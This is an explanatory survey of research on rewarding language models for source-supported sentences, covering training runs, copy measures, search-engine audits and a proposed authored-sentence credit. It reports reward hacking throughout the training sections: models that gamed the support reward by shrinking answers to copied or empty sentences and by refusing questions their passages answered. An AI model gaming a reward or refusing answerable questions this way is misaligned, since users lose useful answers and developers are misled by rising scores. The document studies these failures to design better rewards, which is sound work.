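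The rule can also count a false sentence as copied. In one of Durmus and colleagues' examples, an article says that the footballers Ross Wallace and Steven Reid could return for a Premier League match, but the summary names Dean Marney and Steven Reid. Seven of the summary's 13 words appear in the article as one unbroken run, so the rule of Pham and colleagues counts the sentence as copied. Sentences of four words or fewer never count as copied, even when copied word for word, because they can't contain a five-word run.

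ROUGE-L gives the close paraphrase a high score, 0.80, but gives the swapped claim the same score. It also scores synthesis low, whether or not it is faithful, because it compares each claim with only one source sentence at a time. The least similar third in the earlier table therefore probably contains both sound combinations of several sentences and inventions, and a checker that is bad at combining evidence would reject both.

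The swapped claim and the copy both have 100% coverage. Their density scores differ, but the swapped claim has a similar density to the close paraphrase. Coverage is even less informative for longer sources, because they contain most common words.

None of these measures shows whether a sentence is correct. In the biomedical study *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, models write a passage of evidence for each health claim, and the researchers measure how much of its wording matches trusted reference evidence. They use this overlap as a secondary check for empty or mechanically copied output, because it can't distinguish a faithful paraphrase from an invention in similar wording. Their results show that ranking models by overlap can mislead. Among the language models that wrote evidence, a fine-tuned Gemma-4-31B gave the best verdicts, but its ROUGE-L overlap score of 0.053 was one of the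 two lowest of all the complete runs.

Entailment models don't give a reliable answer either. The study had four of them judge whether the reference evidence supports the generated evidence, and the share of cases judged supported ranged from 7.6% to 67.2% depending on the model. Human judgement was more useful, but two annotators with a biotechnology background agreed only modestly on whether the evidence supported the verdict (kappa 0.39, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

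## What models learn when trained on a support reward

When an untrained model answers the same question several times, the answers that copy more earn a higher support reward. A model trained on that reward might learn to copy, or to write more reliable sentences of its own. Pham and colleagues trained small open models on the reward, with and without the usual defences, and measured what changed.

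### The training set-up

The questions came from ASQA (2,850) and RAGTruth (839). Each ASQA question came with five passages and each RAGTruth question with three, so the model never searched. The prompt told the model to answer completely in its own words, using only the passages, and to say so if the passages didn't contain the answer. It also ruled out citation markers, so the checker compared each sentence with all the supplied passages. The support reward didn't depend on whether the model used its own words.

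Each GRPO run went through the questions once, sampling eight answers per question. The plain run used only the support reward. One defended run added the KL penalty, and another kept that penalty and also subtracted points for copying. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) samples no new answers during training, so Pham and colleagues took pairs of answers the untrained model had written to the same question and trained it to prefer the one with the higher support reward.

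The table gives results on ASQA's evaluation questions. All columns except "words" are percentages. The "empty" column is the share of supported authored sentences that also pass with only the question as evidence. A refusal is an answer in which every sentence declines to answer. Exact match is the share of ASQA's reference short answers that appear in the text.

| Run | Reward | Copy share | Words | No authored sentence | Empty | Refusals | Exact match |
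|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 15.4 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Plain GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 81.0 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 19.5 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO, copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 1.3 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 55.7 | 37.2 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |
| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 44.9 | 59.7 | 24.7 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 43.8 |
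| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 87.3 | 45.5 | 24.0 | 47.9 | 25.8 | 7.0 | 35.2 |
| Plain GRPO | 99.8 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 58.9 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

### Plain GRPO left one mostly copied sentence

Under plain GRPO, Qwen3.5-9B's reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9 while its answers got worse. They shrank from 73.5 words to 13.7, about one sentence, and the copy share rose from 38.8% to 72.8%. By the end, 81% of answers had no authored sentence. Exact match fell from 45.5 to 27.6. ASQA's questions usually have several correct short answers, so a single sentence often covers only some of them.

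Multiplying the average length by the copy share gives a rough count of copied words, about 29 per answer before training and 10 after. The number of words not copied fell from about 45 to 4. So the policy copied less text, and the copy share rose because the policy dropped nearly all of its own wording.

Answers get shorter because the reward averages over sentences, so one safe sentence can score higher than a longer answer. Suppose an answer's first sentence passes 95% of the time and each later one 85% (invented figures). A five-sentence answer then scores 0.87 on average, while the first sentence alone scores 0.95. In the actual run, answers shrank within the first quarter of training, and the copy share passed 70% by the middle.

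After training, four in five answers no longer contained any authored sentences, so a common evaluation metric, the share of authored sentences with support, left those answers out. Under the smaller MiniCheck, which was not used in training, that share rose from 82.5% to 96.1%. A developer tracking only this number would miss the problem and conclude that the model had learned to write more reliably.

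### The KL penalty raised refusals

With the KL penalty, Qwen3.5-9B's copy share ended at 39.2%, almost where it started. Refusals rose from 6.1% to 14.7%, answers became about 13 words shorter, and the empty share rose by seven points. Refusals explain nearly all of the fall in exact match. Assuming that refusals never contain a correct short answer, exact match on the questions the model answered was about 48.5 before training and 49.0 afterwards.

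Pham and colleagues count the extra refusals as a shortcut, but the prompt had asked the model to decline when the passages lacked the answer. Across their four models and five sets of questions, the Gemma judge found that the passages didn't answer 79.0% of the questions that the KL-trained policies declined, compared with 85.4% for the untrained models. Most of these refusals therefore followed the instructions, but some didn't. When asked for the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, the KL-trained Qwen3.5-4B replied that the passages didn't contain the answer, although the passage stated that California doesn't tax winnings from its own lottery.

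Pham and colleagues also cite *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which shows that a KL penalty doesn't prevent reward hacking when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning very large errors are relatively common. That result probably doesn't explain this run, because a reward between 0 and 1 can't be wrong by more than 1. The simpler explanation is that the untrained model already declined some questions, so the KL penalty for declining more was small.

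### The copy penalty made refusing the best option

The copy penalty subtracts λ times an answer's copy share from its reward. For each model, Pham and colleagues set λ to the gap between the acceptance rates of copied and authored sentences in the model's own answers to the training questions. This gap was 0.071 for Qwen3.5-9B. By the straight-line formula, copying should then bring no extra reward on average.

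The policy copied less, at 11.8%, but it declined to answer 64.5% of ASQA questions. Its entire answer to one ELI5 question was "The provided passages do not contain the answer to this question."

The checker must have accepted most of these refusals. If it had rejected them all, the reported reward could not have exceeded 35.5, the percentage of questions the policy still answered. For the reward to reach 92.0, the refusals must have averaged at least 87%. The empty share rose to 67.4% in the same run, so the checker probably accepts a refusal when given only the question, since a question doesn't contain its own answer.

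Accepting a refusal is a checker error when the passages contain the answer, though shared wording does not cause it. The judge found that the passages at least partly answered 47.2% of the 3,821 questions that the copy-penalised policies declined. A checker that recognised false refusals would remove much of the reward for refusing.

With such a checker, the penalty could hardly have worked. At the acceptance rates measured on ASQA, a copied sentence earns about 0.958 − 0.071 = 0.887 and an authored one about 0.847. A refusal that the checker accepts copies nothing, so it earns 1. Raising λ would widen the gap between refusing and copying, but it would not make authored sentences more attractive than refusals.

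The policy can also avoid the copy penalty by writing an empty sentence. Asked what kind of series *Game of Thrones* is, Llama-3.2-3B mentioned the medieval-like setting, the political intrigue and the novels it is based on before this training. After training with the KL penalty, it answered "Game of Thrones is a fantasy series", which Pham and colleagues count as copied. After training with the copy penalty, it answered "The series is a fantasy series", which they count as empty.

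### DPO copied more even on matched pairs

DPO raised Qwen3.5-9B's copy share to 53.4% and cut its answers to 55.7 words. The number of copied words per answer stayed at roughly 29, so the share again rose because the model wrote fewer words of its own. Refusals fell from 6.1% to 1.7%, whereas the KL penalty had raised them.

The preferred answer in a pair may be the one that copies more. To control for this, Pham and colleagues trained another model only on pairs whose answers differed by at most 0.02 in copy share and at most one sentence in length. The copy share still rose to 44.9%, and the share of answers with no authored sentence rose from 15.4% to 24.7%.

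Using matched pairs instead of ordinary ones cut the increase in copying by more than half, but it cut the gain in reward by about the same proportion. The copy share rose by 6.1 points instead of 14.6, and the reward rose by 3.3 points instead of 7.5.

Pham and colleagues conclude that preferring better-supported answers is enough to move a model's wording closer to its passages. This probably happens through close paraphrase. Matching pairs of answers on shared five-word runs does not control for shorter shared phrases, and the checker accepts authored sentences more often the closer they stay to a source sentence. The preferred answer in a matched pair may therefore still follow its source more closely than the other answer, and a model that learns to do the same will sometimes produce longer shared runs too. Matching pairs on ROUGE-L as well could test this explanation.

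### Llama-3.1-8B stopped copying and said almost nothing

Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, copied less after training with plain GRPO. Its copy share started at 45.5%, higher than Qwen3.5-9B's, and fell to 4.6%. Its reward reached 99.8 with answers that averaged 7.6 words, and its two most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Exact match fell from 35.2 to 0.5, so the answers contained almost nothing that the questions asked for.

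Even a checker that makes no mistakes would reward these empty sentences, as it would copying, because a passage about a film does support the claim that somebody made one. The smaller MiniCheck also accepted 99.8% of the authored sentences.

This run would have looked like a success if judged by the copy measure alone. The copy share is low partly because these stock sentences are too short for the five-word rule.

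The KL penalty prevented this collapse. With it, Llama-3.1-8B kept its exact match on ASQA within a point of the untrained model, and its answers shrank only from about 24 words to 21. Instead, its copy share rose by nearly five points. This fits how a KL penalty works, since it mainly blocks behaviour that the untrained model almost never shows.

The two plain GRPO runs had the same reward, checker and settings, but ended at opposite extremes of copying. Pham and colleagues don't establish why. Llama's untrained answers were already short, and nearly half contained no authored sentence, so the two models started with quite different answers. Chance could also explain the difference, since each model had only one run.

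### The same defences on four models

For a wider comparison, Pham and colleagues trained four models with the KL penalty, the copy penalty and a sentence reward, and tested them on ASQA, RAGTruth, ClapNQ, ELI5 and ExpertQA, a set of questions written by experts. The sentence reward, which was also used with the KL penalty, credits each supported sentence and compares it with every sentence in the group's eight answers. The first number in each cell is the copy share and the second is the refusal rate, both percentages averaged over the five sets.

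| Model | Untrained | KL penalty | Copy penalty | Sentence reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.1 / 4.9 | 27.2 / 23.3 | 6.2 / 79.7 | 30.9 / 11.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 29.8 / 5.3 | 22.7 / 43.9 | 19.7 / 28.1 | 32.9 / 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.0 / 4.7 | 41.3 / 4.0 | 15.5 / 7.0 | 42.6 / 4.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.3 / 4.3 | 49.4 / 3.2 | 18.9 / 7.5 | 49.8 / 2.0 |

With the KL penalty, the Qwen models mostly learned to decline questions, while the Llama models mostly learned to copy. The KL-trained Qwen models declined 44% to 76% of questions on ELI5 and ExpertQA and at most 28% on the other sets. Retrieved passages often don't answer ELI5 questions, so many of these refusals were probably correct.

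The sentence reward raised copying in all 20 combinations of model and question set, as expected given that copied sentences are accepted more often. The median increase was 3.8 points, much smaller than under plain GRPO.

Pham and colleagues count a policy as taking a shortcut if its copy share, empty share or refusal rate rises by more than three points, or if its answers fall below 85% of their original length. By this rule, the three defences took a shortcut in 55 of 60 cases. With a margin of ten points instead of three, the count drops to 29, so about half of the 55 involve fairly small changes.

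The support reward also taught some models to write better. On ClapNQ, the authored error rate of Llama-3.1-8B with the KL penalty fell from 14.0% to 5.6% according to the Gemma judge, and the two checkers not used in training also rated its sentences more reliable. None of the shortcuts explains the improvement, since the model's copy share rose by only 1.8 points, its answers got slightly longer and its refusals didn't change. However, this is one run on 300 questions, with less than one supported authored sentence per answer.

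Higher rewards didn't produce better answers overall. The average reward over the 20 combinations rose from 83.5 to between 90 and 93 for all three defences. Two language-model judges then compared each policy's answers with the untrained model's, with 50% meaning no preference. They preferred the sentence-reward answers 48–50% of the time, the KL-trained ones about 43–44% and the copy-penalised ones 31–35%. The judges were told to treat quoting as neither a merit nor a fault, so the lower percentages probably reflect missing content or errors, not copying.

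The work is a preprint, and each of these training methods had only one run per model. When Pham and colleagues ran a different method on Qwen3.5-4B with three random seeds, the model's authored error rate on ASQA varied from 5.7% to 7.1%. Differences of a point or two between methods therefore mean little, but plain GRPO's effects on length and copying are far larger. The largest model had nine billion parameters. A stronger model that makes fewer mistakes in its own sentences gains less reward from copying, so the effect may be weaker, but empty sentences and accepted refusals would still earn full reward.

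### Earlier rewards for consistency, citations and factuality

Pham and colleagues compare their results with three earlier projects that trained models on related rewards. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) rewarded summaries that an entailment model judged consistent with the article. Pham and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such a reward can make summaries more consistent but less informative. The empty sentences from Llama-3.1-8B are an extreme case of the same problem.

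Pham and colleagues cite *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that a reward based only on precision favours short, less detailed answers. Precision is the share of an answer's claims that are correct. A support reward has the same form, so it gives the policy the same reason to drop its riskier claims. The drop in length in the Qwen3.5-9B run therefore doesn't depend on having passages to copy from.

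*Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-Grained Rewards* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the cited answers of a search assistant. It scores support in units smaller than the whole answer. According to Pham and colleagues, neither this reward nor other fine-grained ones test whether a sentence is copied. Pham and colleagues modelled their own sentence reward partly on this approach, and it led to extra copying in all 20 combinations. That is the nearest evidence about what such a reward teaches, but it is indirect because their policies wrote no citations.

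### Research agents that search for their sources

The policies in these experiments received their passages and wrote a paragraph or two. Research agents choose their own sources and write much longer reports, and the citation reward is only part of their total reward. Zhu and colleagues report how the citation scores of DR Tulu and DeepRubric changed on ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of scientific questions. The rubric column measures how much of the expected content a report covers. Each agent's first row gives its scores after training to imitate example trajectories but before reinforcement learning.

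| Agent | Training steps | Citation precision | Citation recall | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0 | 65.3 | 51.6 | 81.4 |
| DR Tulu | 1,000 | 90.6 | 76.1 | 84.8 |
| DR Tulu | 1,900 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 89.6 |
| DeepRubric | 0 | 83.9 | 61.4 | 78.4 |
| DeepRubric | 75 | 89.3 | 72.1 | 85.3 |
| DeepRubric | 140 | 91.5 | 72.2 | 86.4 |

Neither agent collapsed like the policies trained on support alone, since content coverage rose along with the citation scores. One-sentence answers and refusals score poorly on a rubric that requires particular content, so they are probably no longer an easy way to earn reward. Copying still can be, because about 58% of DeepRubric's criteria call for facts from source documents, and a copied sentence containing the right fact satisfies both such a criterion and the citation judge.

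The rise in citation scores could come from more accurate writing, better choice of sources, more copying or a mixture. Measuring the copy share before and after training would help separate these causes, but neither paper reports this in its main text. The claim that citation rewards make research agents copy is therefore an inference from models that worked with supplied passages.

Shao and colleagues ran an experiment that could supply the missing measurement. They split one DR Tulu training run into two branches, one with the citation reward and one without, and found comparable performance. They conclude that the rubric, not the citation reward, drives the agent's gains. Comparable performance doesn't show that the branches copied equally, because two reports can earn the same score with different amounts of quoted text.

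DR Tulu may also be protected by the new rubric criteria that its training keeps generating. Shao and colleagues expect these to catch verbatim copying, but they demonstrated the effect on a different behaviour. In a small test on one question, some answers began to contain Python code, new criteria penalised the code, and it became less common.

This defence can fail against copying because, after each round, the training procedure removes any of the new criteria on which all the sampled answers score the same. A criterion against copying can therefore work only while some answers copy noticeably less than others. If they all copy heavily, they all get the same low score and the criterion is removed.

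Shao and colleagues released DR Tulu's model, data and training code, which would let other researchers measure copying. They would need to compare each report with the snippets it cites, both before and after reinforcement learning, and in two branches trained with and without the citation reward. If the branch with the reward copied a larger share of its text, and repeated runs gave the same result, that would show that the reward caused the difference.

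## What copying costs the reader, and when it helps

A support reward doesn't measure whether an answer is useful to the person who asked. In Pham and colleagues' training runs, rewards rose but the answers didn't get better overall. People who rate cited answers can likewise find copied text well supported but unhelpful. But they check exact quotations faster than reworded claims, so copying has benefits too.

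### Four search engines in 2023

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) audited four services that answered questions with citations: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. In February and March 2023, they gave each service 1,450 queries, ranging from ordinary Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. Thirty-four raters scored how helpful and informative each answer seemed, from 1 to 5, and checked its citations. On average, the citations fully supported only 51.5% of an answer's sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

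When a citation gave at least partial support, raters also pasted in the supporting sentences from the web page. Liu and colleagues compared the answer with these sentences using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that rises with the number of short word sequences two texts share.

| System | Citation precision | BLEU similarity to the cited text | Perceived utility (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 44.1 | 4.34 |
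| perplexity.ai | 72.7% | 22.3 | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 30.0 | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 28.6 | 4.62 |

Across the four systems, precision has a correlation of −0.96 with perceived utility and 0.80 with similarity to the cited text. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains both correlations. Copying raises precision because a page supports the sentences copied from it, and it lowers utility when those sentences don't answer the question.

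Four systems is a small sample for this argument. If precision and similarity were unrelated, four data points would show a correlation of at least 0.80 in either direction about one time in five. Leaving out Bing Chat also lowers the correlation between precision and similarity to about −0.4, although precision and utility still move in opposite directions. The systems' utility scores differ by less than 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

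Individual answers show the problem more clearly than the correlations do. One of the essay questions asks whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. Bing Chat replied that some researchers credit cooperation and others credit mutation and competition. Both sentences closely follow pages that fully support them, so the answer has perfect citation scores, but the pages are about biological evolution rather than the evolution of society.

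### The same evidence, from quotation to free writing

The four search engines differed in much more than how closely they followed their sources. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, removed most of the other differences. For each of 480 queries, GPT-4 wrote an answer made of quotations and then rewrote it in three increasingly free styles, so every version started from the same evidence. A fifth version listed the source passages.

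| Version | What it does with the evidence | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | lists the source passages | 236 |
| Quoted | joins word-for-word quotations, in quotation marks, with a few words of its own | 57 |
| Paraphrased | rewords the quotations but keeps all their information | 60 |
| Entailed | may drop details and draw conclusions that follow from the quotations | 33 |
| Abstractive | may also add claims that the quotations don't support | 38 |

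Thirty-one raters judged these answers and those of two other systems. One was Google Gemini as of August and September 2024. In the other, GPT-4 answered without sources and Google's Vertex service attached citations afterwards.

As the versions moved away from the source wording, perceived utility rose and the share of fully supported sentences fell. Worledge and colleagues report that utility was over 200% higher for the GPT-4 answers with Vertex citations than for the extractive version. A rating from 1 to 3 can't rise by more than 200%, so the percentage probably comes from a rescaled score. Citations fully supported only 43.4% of the sentences in those GPT-4 answers and 15.0% in Gemini's.

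Rewording alone often didn't make answers more useful. On medical questions, and on questions that need several facts combined, raters found paraphrased answers about as useful as quoted ones. Only the entailed answers, which can leave things out and state a conclusion, were rated more useful. If a policy trained with a support reward moves from copying to close paraphrase, it may therefore look more original on a copy measure without helping the reader.

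Raters took over 40% longer to decide whether the citations supported a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one, and up to three times as long for sentences in the freest answers. To check a quotation, the reader only has to confirm that the source uses the words in the same sense, while checking a paraphrase also means comparing two wordings. The entailed answers were little more than half as long as the quoted ones, so the difference in checking time is probably smaller for a whole answer than per sentence.

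The study also weakens the 2023 audit's finding that answers with more precise citations tend to be less useful. Citation precision stayed between 95% and 100% for all the versions built from chosen quotations, including the more useful ones. Worledge and colleagues attribute this to choosing the evidence before writing. Part of the difference comes from how the two studies define precision. Worledge and colleagues count a citation as precise if it supports at least one claim in the sentence, while Liu and colleagues required full support, or partial support that the other citations complete.

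Attaching citations after writing worked much worse. In samples of citations, 34 of 193 from Vertex and 28 of 244 from Gemini were imprecise. In about 70% of these errors, the cited page shared keywords with the sentence but didn't support it. For example, Vertex cited an International Organization for Standardization style guide for a sentence about the purpose of plain English, probably because both mention being easy to understand. These errors look like the overlap shortcut in a working product, though no matched pairs confirm it.

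### What a string of copied passages leaves out

Copying most clearly fails readers when they need a comparison. Suppose a reader asks whether Estra was a better purchase than Norlin's earlier ones. An answer could copy one sentence saying that the Estra deal was profitable within two years and another saying that the earlier takeovers lost money for a decade. Both sentences would pass any competent source check, but the reader would still have to draw the conclusion.

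The quoted answers in the study by Worledge and colleagues often left readers to draw the conclusion themselves. For example, one query asks whether the directors of two films come from the same country. The quoted answer gives four correct quotations about the films and their directors, from which a reader can work out that one director is Argentine and the other British, but it doesn't include the "no" that opens the entailed answer. Among the reviewed quoted answers to multi-step questions that fell short of the top utility rating, 52.5% stated the premises without the conclusion.

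Liu and colleagues saw the same thing with questions that require combining figures, such as how many Grammy awards Beyoncé has won without Destiny's Child. When no page stated the number, the search engines often listed related facts, such as her total number of awards and the group's first Grammy.

Copied text also keeps the style and length of its source. Worledge and colleagues asked for some explanations suited to a third-grader (about eight years old). One quoted answer said that a "bicameral General Convention" governs the Episcopal Church, while the entailed version described a big team that makes decisions together. Unsuitable style affected 72% of the weaker quoted answers to such requests, and excessive length affected 80% of the weaker ones to medical questions. Still, quoting works well when the sources already state the answer clearly, and 69% to 81% of the quoted answers they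 sampled got the top rating, depending on the type of question.

Copying causes a different problem when sources conflict. Suppose a third source says that the Estra purchase took four years to become profitable. An answer that copies both this sentence and the one giving two years, and cites each correctly, contradicts itself but still earns the full support reward, because the checker compares each sentence only with its source. A useful answer would say that the sources disagree and, if possible, why. Perhaps one counts only operating profit and the other includes the purchase price. No single source contains that explanation, so a checker might reject it.

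When an answer copies text without quotation marks, its citation shows where the fact came from but not whose words the sentence uses. If a critic of Norlin calls the takeover reckless and the answer repeats the sentence unmarked, the critic's opinion reads like the answer's own assessment. Worledge and colleagues note that verbatim copying, paraphrase and the reuse of ideas, when uncited, roughly match three recognised kinds of plagiarism.

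A rubric for research reports can measure some of what a citation score misses, but it detects a missing comparison only if one of its criteria requires that comparison.

### Training a model to copy more

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* that models should copy the wording of their sources because this gives them fewer chances to invent things. They started from the link between copying and fewer errors in RAGTruth.

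Long and colleagues prompted a model to answer in three ways that copy heavily from the source. The first puts relevant source sentences in a sensible order, the second adds short transitions between them, and the third revises a draft up to five times until it copies enough. They filtered these and some ordinary answers by support, copying, relevance and fluency, using AlignScore and MiniCheck to measure support. A language-model judge then ranked the remaining answers by how few distortions and false connections they contained. Long and colleagues used DPO to train three small models to prefer the highest-ranked answers, with only 365 questions.

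The main test of the copy-trained models was FaithEval, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Each question comes with a passage altered to contradict what models have learned, and the correct option is the one that fits the passage. The copy-trained Llama-3-8B chose correctly 92.8% of the time, compared with 80.2% for the best rival method. Across three models, the gains over the best rival were 12.2, 12.6 and 24.5 percentage points.

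These gains overstate the effect of copying. The largest is for a model that was compared only with two methods that involved no training. Of the 365 training questions, 241 came from FaithEval, so the models had trained on questions of the same type as those in the test. ConFiQA, another set of altered passages, gives a fairer comparison because the models hadn't trained on it. Llama-3-8B still made a clear gain there, scoring 5 to 9 points above the best competing method that also hadn't trained on it.

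Where the correct option was known, Long and colleagues also added it to the end of the preferred answer in training, and added wrong options to the other copying answers. Without this step, accuracy on ConFiQA often fell close to the untrained model's. Leaving out the high-copying answers also lowered the scores, so both seem to matter.

In the accuracy tests, the model had to reply with a single letter. The results therefore show that the trained model follows its passage over its memory, but not that people find its written answers more useful. Following the passage is also only good if the passage is right, and the FaithEval passages are false on purpose.

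The benefits were smaller when the evidence was unclear. Long and colleagues split a set of questions about medical abstracts by whether human experts had readily agreed on the answer. The table compares the trained models with their untrained versions, which were told to answer strictly from the passage.

| Model | Experts agreed: untrained / trained | Experts disagreed at first: untrained / trained |
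|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75.5% / 86.9% | 48.9% / 51.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.8% / 84.6% | 46.4% / 44.9% |

Long and colleagues explain that an ambiguous abstract may contain no passage that settles the question, so there is nothing useful to copy. They assume that the supplied passages contain enough information, and they name incomplete passages as a limitation.

Their results also show that more copying isn't always better. CoCoLex, a rival method that steers each word towards the source, produced answers in which about 99% of the words matched the source, usually in very long runs. For the copy-trained model, about 84% matched. On FaithEval with Llama-3-8B, CoCoLex's step-by-step answers contained the correct answer only 17.9% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the copy-trained model. Choosing which passage to copy takes some understanding of the question, which the share of copied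 words doesn't measure.

### Exact quotations behind clinical claims

A model can also write a claim in its own words and put an exact quotation next to it as evidence. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well 14 models do this. They gave each model the same extracts from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and 222 questions that GPT-4o-mini had written from the guidelines. The models had to write each claim as a stand-alone sentence, followed by a short word-for-word quotation.

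A program checked whether each quotation appeared in the cited section, allowing for differences in formatting and for an ellipsis in the middle. DeepSeek V4 Flash then judged whether the quotation supported every part of the claim, given only the question, the claim and the quotation. The table gives percentages of all the claims each model made. For the last column, the same judge model searched the guideline sections for evidence missing from the quotation.

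| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Quotation or section fully supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

The stronger models almost always quoted exactly, but the quotation often didn't cover the whole claim. Across the 14 models, between 21% and 66% of the claims with an exact quotation weren't fully supported by it. Hardly any quotations contradicted their claims. For Claude Opus 5, 347 of the 401 shortfalls were details the quotation didn't mention. In one answer, the model advised a patient to start low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in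 blood pressure. The quotation gave the dose and the purpose but no starting date.

Most of the missing details were in the guideline sections that the models had read, so the problem was mainly which passages they quoted. Longer claims also failed more often, because they contain more details to support. That explains part of the gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 also did better on claims of similar length. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to quote support for every point, most improved but didn't close the gap.

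Two of the researchers independently labelled 70 claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge about as closely as with each other (kappa 0.81 and 0.86 with the judge, 0.85 with each other). The results still probably overstate the models' performance, because every question had an answer in the guidelines. The study also measures only whether the guidelines support a claim, and a claim that matches an outdated guideline can be wrong.

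Scores depend heavily on how much evidence the judge sees. The same Claude Opus 5 claims score 37% against their quotations alone and 85% when the judge can also use the surrounding sections. A reward based on the quotations alone would encourage the policy to choose longer and better quotations, but it would also encourage it to cut each claim down until it restates its quotation, which would bring copying back. A reward based on whole sections would avoid this, but readers would have to find the evidence themselves.

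### Marked quotation and unmarked copying

Long and colleagues argue that copied text is its own evidence and needs no separate attribution system. This is true for a program that can search the source, but a reader sees an ordinary sentence and can't tell that it is a copy, where the copying stops, or whether the model changed a word. In their published prompts for producing these answers, Long and colleagues ask for exact wording but never for quotation marks.

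Quotation marks mean that the exact words appear in the source. Software can check this by matching text, without an entailment model or a judge, which avoids the overlap shortcut. The marks also show which words the writer added. In the study by Worledge and colleagues, 82% of the words in the quoted answers were inside quotation marks, so a reader could see at a glance which 18% needed closer attention.

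Without the matching step, quotation marks can mislead. In the clinical study, 31% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations and 34% of GPT-4.1 mini's failed the exact check, even though the check allowed for formatting differences. A reader who trusted the quotation marks would have mistaken altered or invented wording for the guideline's.

An exact quotation can also misrepresent its source. In an example from Worledge and colleagues, an answer about property rights in India quotes a statement that the right to property is a legal right but not a fundamental one. On the source page, the statement is part of an exam question that asks whether it is correct. Such cases were rare (3 in a sample of 1,383 citations from quoted answers), but exact matching can't detect them, so a person or a judge still has to read the surrounding text.

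The usual copy measures count quoted and unquoted matches alike. Under the five-word rule, a report that quotes its sources openly and one that copies the same sentences without quotation marks have the same copy share, so a penalty on copying would lower their rewards equally. Counting matches inside and outside quotation marks separately would distinguish them.

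## Rewards and checks designed to stop paying for copying

Penalties on copying failed in the training runs described earlier because the policies switched to refusals and empty sentences, which also pass the support check. Pham and colleagues therefore use authored-sentence credit, which rewards only supported sentences that the policy wrote itself and that add information beyond the question. Other remedies aim to fix the checker, add other goals to the reward, or test whether the model uses its evidence.

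### How authored-sentence credit scores a sentence

Each sentence must pass three tests, and failing any of them gives it a credit of zero.

1. The copy test applies the five-word rule. A copied sentence earns nothing, however well supported it is.
2. The test for empty sentences gives the checker the question instead of the passages. If the checker still finds the sentence supported, it earns nothing.
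3. The support test gives the checker the passages. The checker returns a probability p that they support the sentence, and p must be above a threshold κ, set at 0.5.

A sentence that passes all three earns a graded credit:

φ(p) = 1 − ln p / ln κ

The credit is 0 at the threshold and 1 when the checker is certain. It rises fastest just above the threshold, so going from p = 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.26, while going from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.15.

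The method then compares sentences instead of answers. It pools all the sentences from the eight answers to a question, subtracts the pool's mean credit from each sentence's credit, and divides by the pool's standard deviation. Every token in a sentence receives the resulting advantage, while the spaces between sentences and the token that ends the answer receive zero. The rest of GRPO stays the same, including the KL penalty, and the only extra checking is one more call per authored sentence.

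Suppose a user asks, "Was Norlin's purchase of Estra a success?", and the policy writes two answers from the invented sources used earlier. The first answer contains the first two sentences in the table, and the second contains the other two. The checker accepts the last sentence with p = 0.9, so its credit is 1 − ln 0.9 / ln 0.5 = 0.848. Across the four sentences, the mean credit is 0.212 and the standard deviation is 0.367.

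| Sentence | Kind | Credit | Advantage | Advantage under the support reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The purchase was profitable within two years. | copied | 0 | −0.58 | +1 |
| Norlin purchased Estra. | empty | 0 | −0.58 | +1 |
| The Estra deal never made a profit. | unsupported | 0 | −0.58 | −1 |
| The Estra deal made money far sooner than Norlin's previous ones. | authored and supported | 0.848 | +1.73 | −1 |

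The last column shows ordinary GRPO with the support reward. The first answer scores 1 and the second 0.5, so training would reinforce the copied and empty sentences and discourage the only one that draws a conclusion. Authored-sentence credit reinforces only that sentence. A sentence that fails a test always gets the lowest advantage in its group, which is negative if any sentence in the group earns credit. If no sentence earns credit, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

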